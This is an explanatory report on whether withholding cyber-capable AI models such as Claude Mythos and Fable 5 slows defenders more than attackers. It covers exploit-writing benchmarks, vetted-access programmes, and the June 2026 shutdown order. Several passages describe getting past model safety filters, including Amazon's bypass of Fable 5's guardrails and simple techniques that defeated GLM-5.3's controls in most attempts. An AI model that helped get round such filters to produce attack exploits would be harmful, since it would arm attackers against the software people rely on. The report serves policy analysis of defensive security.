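# Does holding back cyber-capable AI models slow defenders more than attackers?

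## What is being delayed, and who are the defenders and attackers?

Cyber-capable AI models are general-purpose language models that can find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Since April 2026, several developers have kept such models from the public, and the US government did so for a short time. A hold is a period in which a finished model stays out of general release.

Security specialists disagree about who benefits when a cyber-capable model is held back. Critics argue that the delay mainly hurts defenders, because the people who repair software go without a tool they would have used lawfully at once. Meanwhile, they say, well-resourced states build or steal an equivalent, so the most dangerous attackers lose little. Supporters answer that repairing software everywhere takes months, while an attack tool is useful the day it arrives. They think a delay gives defenders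 time to repair the most important programs before cheap, equally capable tools reach criminals and amateurs who could never have built their own.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner did not allow, such as running the attacker's commands. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because writing one is often harder than finding the flaw.

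*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Vulnerabilities like these pass through five stages.

1. Discovery. Somebody finds the flaw. As long as Mozilla, which makes Firefox, does not know about it, the flaw is a zero-day: no fix exists, and every copy of the browser is open to whoever holds the secret.
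2. Report. A well-meaning finder checks that the flaw is real and tells the maker in private. For the flaws its models find, Anthropic pays outside professionals to validate the most serious reports first, so that maintainers do not drown in them. It publishes the details at most 90 plus 45 days after the report.
3. Fix. The maker's programmers change the code and test that the change breaks nothing else.
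4. Publication of the fix. Mozilla shipped its repairs in Firefox 148. From then on each flaw was an n-day, meaning one that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remains open on every machine still running the old version.
5. Installation. A home user may get version 148 at the next restart. A hospital can take far longer if its staff must first test an update alongside medical equipment.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching users. It is dangerous because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where to look for the flaw. Turning a fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's next model little more than a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change, and it wrote the exploits unaided. One exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine,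 took half a day and cost under $1,000.

Some attackers exploit flaws before a fix is available. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) quotes Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, who put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that on average exploitation comes before the fix. Her figure comes from a social-media thread, and such an average covers only the flaws that attackers do use, but it is still a reason not to treat the patch gap as the whole danger.

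Fixing time is the time a defender needs to verify a flaw, write the fix and install it everywhere. Several different people usually share that work, and the queue in front of them has grown. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

### What Mythos Preview could do, and why Anthropic withheld it

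On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model's hacking ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically for hacking.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and experiment. They ran many copies in parallel on different files, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and had another copy filter out trivial reports. The model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in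 total and produced several dozen other findings. When contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases.

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding them, with about 500 zero-days found in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But it was poor at turning flaws into exploits. In several hundred attempts at the Firefox 147 flaws, it produced a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a rerun of the experiment. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels, from a basic crash to full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview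 reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

The model sometimes failed. For example, it found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Still, users needed much less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

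Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this exploit-building as a primary reason for the limited release. They worried most that the model could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that attackers could also aim such a model at known, unpatched vulnerabilities as well as new ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that selling the model openly would have handed attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits".

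Anthropic's reasoning was about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage in the short run if developers released models carelessly. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that throw random input at a program until it crashes. Fuzzers raised the same fear when they were new and did help some attackers, but are now a standard part of defence. At the time of the announcement, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement for Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders, said that others would soon have the same capability. Anthropic meant to release models of this class once it had filters that could detect and block the most dangerous requests, and planned to try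 those filters first on a less capable model.

### Four kinds of delay

People use the word "delay" for four different arrangements, and the dispute comes out differently for each.

In a total hold, no outside defender can use the model either. The critics' argument is strongest here, because the only outsiders with the capability are those who got it some other way. Total holds have been rare. Mowshowitz cites GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 out of general caution, as the only precedent for keeping a model from the public altogether. The closest case since then came in June 2026, when even approved users briefly lost access to Claude Mythos 5, until the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it.

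Vetted access lets selected defenders use a model before the public does. Mythos Preview went out this way to large technology companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar release at the time. Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access. Anthropic's newest restricted model, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, goes only to organisations the company has approved. Because some defenders do have access, critics of vetted access object to who is left out. Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese developer Z.ai made this objection in August 2026, arguing that advanced defensive tools should also reach open-source developers and smaller security teams.

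A safeguarded release is a public release with filters that refuse or divert high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026, with riskier queries sent to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave vetted defenders the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted, under the name Mythos 5. As of late 2026, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 also share a model but have different rules.

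Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scores 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1, which the company restricted to vetted users. Yet it offers Opus 5.5 far more widely, with filters that block some requests. The effect of such a release on defenders and attackers therefore depends heavily on how well the filters tell them apart. A software maintainer who wants to prove that a flaw is real asks for much the same thing as an attacker. If the filter refuses both, the maintainer loses the model's help, while the attacker may still get it by rewording the request.

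The fourth kind of delay is postponing the publication of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can also use such a model for attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

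Chinese developers publish the leading open-weight models, and by late 2026 three of them had set some limit on doing so:

- Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would postpone the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The controls did not hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, and judged the model strong at building complete exploits.
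- Moonshot weakened its model as well as waiting. It left cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the change, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). That was still better than its predecessor.
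- DeepSeek adopted a written policy in December, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises. The company now judges downloadable weights separately from its website and programming interface, and tests the weights without the safeguards that its own service would add. In the highest of three risk tiers it will not publish weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

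Delaying the release of a model's weights can do defenders very little harm. If the developer sells the model as an online service in the meantime, most defenders can use it there, and only those who cannot send their code to an outside company lose out. Attackers have to wait for the version without filters. But a short delay gives defenders little extra time. A two-week delay, for example, is about a tenth of the 135 days that Anthropic may wait before it publishes a flaw's details.

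### The defenders

Large vendors such as Microsoft and Apple employ security teams, write their own fixes and run their own update systems. They are the obvious candidates for vetted access and have plenty of work to use it for. Hendrix and Faler note that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly release.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often depends on volunteers. Vendors build their products on it, so a flaw in one small project can reach millions of machines. Volunteer maintainers have the least time to spare, so a model that produces a hundred more bug reports doesn't help them unless the model or someone else also checks the reports and drafts the fixes.

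Security firms look for weaknesses on behalf of clients and often have to write an exploit to show that an intruder could get in, so they are the group most likely to have a filter block their work. They also have alternatives. One firm, Aisle, said in June 2026 that its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

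Most organisations, including hospitals and schools, only install the updates their suppliers release. A hospital could not repair Windows even if it had the strongest AI model. It might use the model to check its settings or to move off old systems faster, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but weaker public models can already help with both. Otherwise it depends on how fast its suppliers write fixes and how fast its own staff install them. Holding a model back therefore does little direct harm to such an organisation, and could help it a good deal if its suppliers use the time well.

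### The attackers

State-backed attackers have money, trained staff and patience. They are also the most likely to get equivalent capability without the release, by building, stealing or copying it. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sponsors of attacks on infrastructure.

Organised criminals work for profit and buy much of what they need. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a dark economy of payment services, markets for attack tools, and brokers who sell access to networks. He also lists quasi-state campaigns, so criminals and governments can't be cleanly separated. Saxe thinks no single task limits most of this trade, but that a privately run model that helps with many tasks at once could transform it. Open-weight models can be run privately, so they are central to the question of how holding back models affects criminals.

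Unskilled opportunists lack the expertise to write an exploit and usually cannot afford a good one. They gain most from falling prices and from a model that a beginner can leave working overnight. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

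Holding back a model most hinders attackers who have no other way to get similar capabilities, mainly opportunists and poorer criminals. Critics of the delay usually have state services in mind, while supporters are thinking of all other attackers. Both can be right about the attackers they describe, but that leaves open how much harm each group of attackers would do and how long each would have to wait.

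## Why do many security experts say that a delay disarms defenders?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after releasing them. Two days later, a group of security professionals published an open letter saying that the order hurt defenders and did little to stop attackers. The letter is the best-known statement of the critics' case, and the shutdown is the closest that case has come to a real-world test.

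### The order and its reversal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House on the Thursday that Fable 5's guardrails could fail, because Amazon's researchers had got round one of them. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs the next day from anonymous officials' accounts. The White House took Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), and senior officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to persuade him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei answered that the bypass was specific and far less dangerous than one that removed every guardrail. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department.

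The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials wanted to block Americans too and used export control only as the legal tool, as he told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The shutdown even affected the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

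Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began lifting the hold on 26 June, when he let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The letter's argument

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It had over 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, the founder of Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests open-source software, and senior security staff at Adobe and Zoom.

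The signatories argue that finding flaws is part of writing secure code. Programmers have to check both new code and decades of older code, and find the flaws before an adversary does. On this view, the behaviour Amazon reported was ordinary code review and should not count as an offensive capability. A proof of concept, a short piece of code showing that a flaw is real, is harder to classify, and Fable 5 had produced one. Stamos granted that a proof of concept can give an attacker a blueprint, but said that security teams need it to understand what they are fixing. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a complete attack that ran by itself. Drawing the line between a proof of concept and a complete attack is sensible, but it depends on Fable 5's filters blocking the rest of what the shared model can do.

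The letter also says that other models could do the same, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models, and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. Anthropic's later tests support this claim. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. However, the tests cover only the findings in that report, so they don't show what a more thorough bypass of Fable 5 would have given an attacker.

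The remaining premises are about China. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the letter as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "only months behind the best American models". If so, holding back an American model delays anyone who can run a Chinese one by a few months at most. The letter adds that China's government probably has private capabilities beyond anything published, which would make the delay even shorter for Chinese state hackers. Stamos was blunter, telling Axios that "we know the Chinese are using and stockpiling these vulnerabilities". Both premises need evidence from outside the letter, which later sections look for.

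On these premises, a delay takes the tool away mainly from people who obey it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not. If an American model becomes unavailable, a bank's security team cannot simply move its source code to a Chinese online service, but a criminal can switch without anyone's approval.

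AI Village, which helped draft the letter, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding tools to keep up as attackers exploit reported flaws sooner. Many of these developers are not US citizens, so an order against foreigners affects people whose code runs on American machines. Swire makes a similar point about allies, arguing that if major European banks go down, the United States will be hurt too because the financial systems are connected.

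Mozilla's figures, cited by Scientific American, give some idea of how much defenders lose when they drop from the best model to the next best. The Firefox team used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in version 150 of the browser. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had uncovered 22 security-sensitive bugs for version 148. The two efforts may also have differed in scale, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap that large makes it plausible that losing access to the strongest model for a long time would leave many flaws unfound.

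### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and the reason in the legal documents differed from the one that dominated the news. Lutnick's letter of 12 June referred to the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Export-control lawyers use the term "diversion" when a product reaches a forbidden user after its lawful release. Lutnick gave no evidence for this risk. Bloomberg's report, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that the letter cited the laws that allowed the restrictions but did not explain why they were necessary.

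Diversion remained the official reason for the controls until they ended. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations on 26 June, he wrote that his department had evaluated the diversion risks and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He cited a new evaluation of the same risks when he withdrew the controls on 30 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that no other department had reviewed it and that the law did not require one to, according to S&P Global (2026).

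Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. His source did not make clear which group it was or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the order. If the suspicion was right, it weakens the letter's argument, because the signatories assume that Chinese state hackers have comparable tools of their own. A group that relied on Mythos would lose access when Anthropic turned the model off, and could no longer train a copy on its answers. Even so, barring all foreigners is a crude way to shut out one group.

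The two sides also disagree about what the bypass unlocked. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A White House official said that after the NSA looked at Amazon's findings, they felt they had "proof". Anthropic says the technique unlocked one borderline behaviour and nothing specific to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, described them as support for defensive work. So far Anthropic's account has more detail behind it than the government's, which rests on anonymous statements and an unpublished NSA check. But if the officials were right, Anthropic had in effect put Mythos on general sale, and the case for pulling it would be much stronger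 than the letter suggests.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that he had declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sources told Fox Business that the release was meant to be the first test of a 2 June executive order that set up voluntary government checks of advanced models. A source close to Anthropic disputed the account of a refusal, telling Fox Business that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government approved the release beforehand. The dispute helps explain why officials chose such a drastic measure over a negotiated repair,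 though it has little to do with whether a hold favours attackers.

### Replies to the letter

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, wrote that the letter contradicts itself. The signatories say that the order took the best models away from defenders, but also that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little because of the order.

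The signatories can answer that what Amazon reported was commonplace, while the models as a whole were the best available. But that answer limits the damage they can attribute to the order. A security team that lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it lost only Fable 5's advantage over those models, and Fable 5's filters had already reduced that advantage for security work. According to the letter, the filters became a "source of humor" among security specialists on launch day. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, but very few defenders had access to it. Korman pointed out that most would still be unable to use it with the order lifted, because Glasswing was so exclusive. SC Media put Glasswing's membership at about 200 organisations.

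According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, the Eastern Herald found that some signatories had spent April warning about the dangers of Mythos. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, attacked them for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, criticized Anthropic instead, writing, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," in a post quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. But he also noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the limits on encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

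No prominent security expert outside government seems to have backed the order in public. That is some evidence about professional opinion, but a list of signatures leaves out specialists who were unsure, and anyone who had seen classified evidence could not discuss it.

In its statement, AI Village concedes more than the letter's headline claims suggest. It accepts that states may regulate such models, that determined attackers can get around guardrails, and that guardrails offer limited protection in the long run. It objects that every language model has these weaknesses, so a government that demanded perfect resistance could not apply the rule consistently. This is a good argument against singling out Anthropic but a weaker one against delay in general, because someone who thinks all guardrails will eventually fail could reasonably conclude that every developer should release more slowly.

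### Money and politics

Many signatories work for companies that sell security products and want strong models to build them with. Stamos, for example, is chief product officer at Corridor. But SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security, and people in that job have to clean up after an attack whichever model made it possible. Moussouris had a closer tie, since Anthropic had brought her in to help assess Amazon's concerns. The administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read Amazon's findings correctly.

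Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and a long shutdown could have frightened investors. Amazon's motives are less clear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it stood to lose from the order its warning helped bring about, but The Next Web also describes it as a competitor. A person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

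Before the order, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, benefited commercially from the shutdown. It launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the ban as a reason not to rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, The Next Web reported.

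### What the shutdown cost

No one appears to have published a measurement of the shutdown's effect on either side, such as how many flaws defenders failed to find during those weeks or how many attacks the order prevented.

Any effect would have been hard to see. Both models had been out for only three days, so few teams can have come to depend on them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that all its other models would stay available, and defenders could also use GPT-5.5. The controls lasted 18 days, while a single serious flaw can take months to go from report to installed fix. Critics should expect the least damage from a short hold with good substitutes, so the lack of visible harm does not refute them. For the same reasons, the lack of a visible wave of attacks after 1 July would not show that the order had been unnecessary.

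Some of the harm to defenders continued after the order ended. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic said it would refine the filter, so it may flag fewer harmless requests over time.

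Stamos was more worried about the precedent. He and others argued that if a government punishes a developer because its model can find flaws, developers may remove abilities that defenders already use. OpenAI did become more cautious. On 26 June, after talks with officials, it said it would at first limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and added that it did not want such reviews to become the norm. In its letter of 30 June, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose licences if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* had already advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models and prepare to reroute it.

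## When would a delay cost defenders more time than attackers?

The June shutdown was too short to show how a long hold would affect each side. The effect would depend on how long the hold lasts, how soon attackers could get a similar model some other way, and how long defenders take to fix their software.

### A worked example

An attacker can start on the day of public release, or earlier if it has its own route, meaning any way of getting equivalent capability without the release. A defender is ready once it has had access to the model for the whole of its fixing time. Exposure is the time between those two dates, when the attacker has the capability and the defender has not yet fixed what it can find:

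exposure = (access date + fixing time) − (release date or own route, whichever is earlier)

A negative result counts as zero, because a defender who finishes early has no exposure.

Suppose a developer finishes a model at month 0. State attackers could get an equivalent by month 2 and criminals by month 6, and defenders need four months to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. These numbers are illustrative, and later sections cover what evidence exists for real ones.

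| Choice | States start | Criminals start | Defenders ready | Exposure to states | Exposure to criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at month 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Six-month total hold | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Six-month hold, vetted access from month 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Six-month total hold, defenders prepare | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The second row shows the critics' case. Criminals and defenders both wait six months, so exposure to criminals starts later but still lasts four months. States don't wait, and their head start doubles exposure to them.

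With vetted access, defenders start at month 0 and finish at month 4. That is two months too late to stop states but two months ahead of criminals.

In the last row, defenders cannot use the new model but spend the six months preparing with the tools they already have. They might clear old bug reports, automate their tests and install updates faster, so that they need one month after the release instead of four. Compared with immediate release, they are exposed to criminals for three fewer months and to states for one more month.

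A total hold that ends before an attacker's own route opens does nothing by itself, because it delays defenders and the attacker equally. Each month the hold continues after that route opens adds a month of exposure. A total hold therefore helps against an attacker only if defenders use it to prepare and save more time than the overrun adds. In the example, preparation saves defenders three months. The hold overruns the states' route by four months, so defenders end up a month worse off against states. It doesn't overrun the criminals' route, so they end up three months better off against criminals.

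The hold reduces total harm if a month of exposure to states causes less than three times the harm of a month of exposure to criminals. If defenders could do the same preparation in a shorter, four-month hold, they would be exposed to states for three months and to criminals for one, both shorter periods than under immediate release.

When vetted defenders have access to a model during a hold, the natural time to end the hold is when they finish their fixes, because it gives them no further benefit. In the example, four months would protect them as well as six. Defenders without access only lose time in the last two months, unless someone else's fixes reach them.

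### Would attackers have had the capability anyway?

The example's result depends mostly on when each side is assumed to get the capability by its own route. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) treat the same issue as central in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after OpenAI had withheld its larger GPT-2 models. They ask more broadly whether publishing AI research does more to help misuse or to prevent it. Their first factor is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The more likely attackers are to discover it themselves or get it from each other, the less the publication matters.

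A third possibility is that another research group would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could excuse its own publication by pointing to the next one. This is sensible advice for a norm among developers who might follow it. But a government deciding whether to hold back one American model can't assume that Chinese developers will do the same, so it has to count their releases among the ways attackers could get similar capabilities without that model.

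The second factor is whether attackers can understand and use what they get. Together, the two factors mean that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". A strong intelligence service may be above the zone and a complete beginner below it. Working exploit code extends the zone to less skilled attackers, because almost anyone can run it. A model that lets people with no security training obtain an exploit overnight, as Mythos Preview did for Anthropic's engineers, should extend it further.

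Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable states, since many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. This is a fair criticism of the open letter's point about China's private capabilities, which concerns only state hackers.

Defenders may also be able to find a substitute for a withheld model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the time each side needs to find an adequate substitute as random. Under its assumptions, restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they tend to find substitutes faster than defenders do. In the worked example, if defenders could use a comparable model through another company's vetted programme from month 1, they would be ready at month 5 even under a six-month total hold. They would be exposed to states for three months and not to criminals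 at all, which is better than the result of immediate release. A substitute on open sale, as GPT-5.5 was during the Fable 5 shutdown, would not give defenders this advantage, because attackers could buy it too.

How useful the model is to each side also matters. In one of Commey's examples, attackers have about an 86% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders about 39%. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more than four times as much capability to defenders by the end of the year, because fewer defenders would have found a substitute. If it is five times as useful to attackers, release adds slightly more to attackers. Opportunists with no substitute gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

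### Can defenders turn the model into fixes?

Shevlane and Dafoe's remaining factors concern the defence: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors favour defenders in the case of software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can carry it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

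They doubted that AI research in general would be as easy to defend against as software flaws, because much AI misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That doubt applies less to cyber-capable models, which mostly threaten software. But releasing a model still differs from disclosing an ordinary flaw. A newly released model can find many unfixed flaws in many programs at once, whereas a disclosure covers a single flaw, which the software's maker has usually been warned about privately. The custom of warning the maker first is closer to vetted access than to immediate release.

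*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, and discusses how AI might change each. Lohn found no single answer, but several of the arguments affect the dates in the worked example.

Some factors lengthen the time defenders need. Installing a patch has historically taken much longer than writing it, because an update can interrupt a service or break something else. Lohn cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which grounded flights. He therefore expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. If defenders in the example spent one of their four months writing fixes and three installing them, a model that wrote fixes twice as fast would save only two weeks. A company may also need weeks to approve a new tool, so its defenders would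 start using the model after the official access date.

Exposure may overstate the danger. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens in them and can disconnect systems that are too risky to leave online. Attackers usually have to get past several layers of protection, and one mistake may give them away. Defenders can also run large AI models on their own machines, whereas an intruder who did so on a victim's network might attract attention. A well-run bank could therefore be fairly safe even with unpatched flaws. A small water utility has fewer of these protections, although Lohn thinks widely available expert-level AI would help smaller organisations catch up.

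In one thought experiment, Lohn questions whether a defender can ever be "ready". A strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker offensive AI finds only a thousand. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one can, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. But if each finds a partly random selection, one weakness that the defender missed may be enough for the attacker. The worked example assumes the first case. If the second is closer to the truth, early access reduces the number of weaknesses but doesn't eliminate them, so zero months of exposure does not mean complete safety.

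### Adaptation buffers

The case for delay is strongest when the delay is meant to give defenders a limited time to prepare. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

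Toner does not think restrictions can last, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A rule aimed at the most advanced models can focus on a few very large projects, but a rule meant to keep a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from everyone would have to cover more people each year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

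Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she supports limited efforts to do that, including the existing lag before equivalent open models appear. Or researchers can forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Many of the cybersecurity preparations she suggests don't need the new model. They include training critical infrastructure operators and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

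Early forecasting would help defenders in the worked example. Suppose a forecast had led them to cut their fixing time to one month by the time the developer finished the model. Immediate release would then leave them exposed to both states and criminals for one month. A six-month total hold would raise their exposure to states to five months without reducing their exposure to criminals. A total hold helps through preparation that would not have happened without it, so it helps less if defenders have already acted on a warning.

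Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) apply her idea to vetted access and worry more that defenders will waste the time. They compare this risk to China's "zero Covid" policy. Lockdowns kept infections low for about two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. For cyber defense, they say, the equivalent of vaccination is deciding which defenders need help most, building tools those defenders can use, and sending people to install them. They add that delay keeps useful products off the market and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

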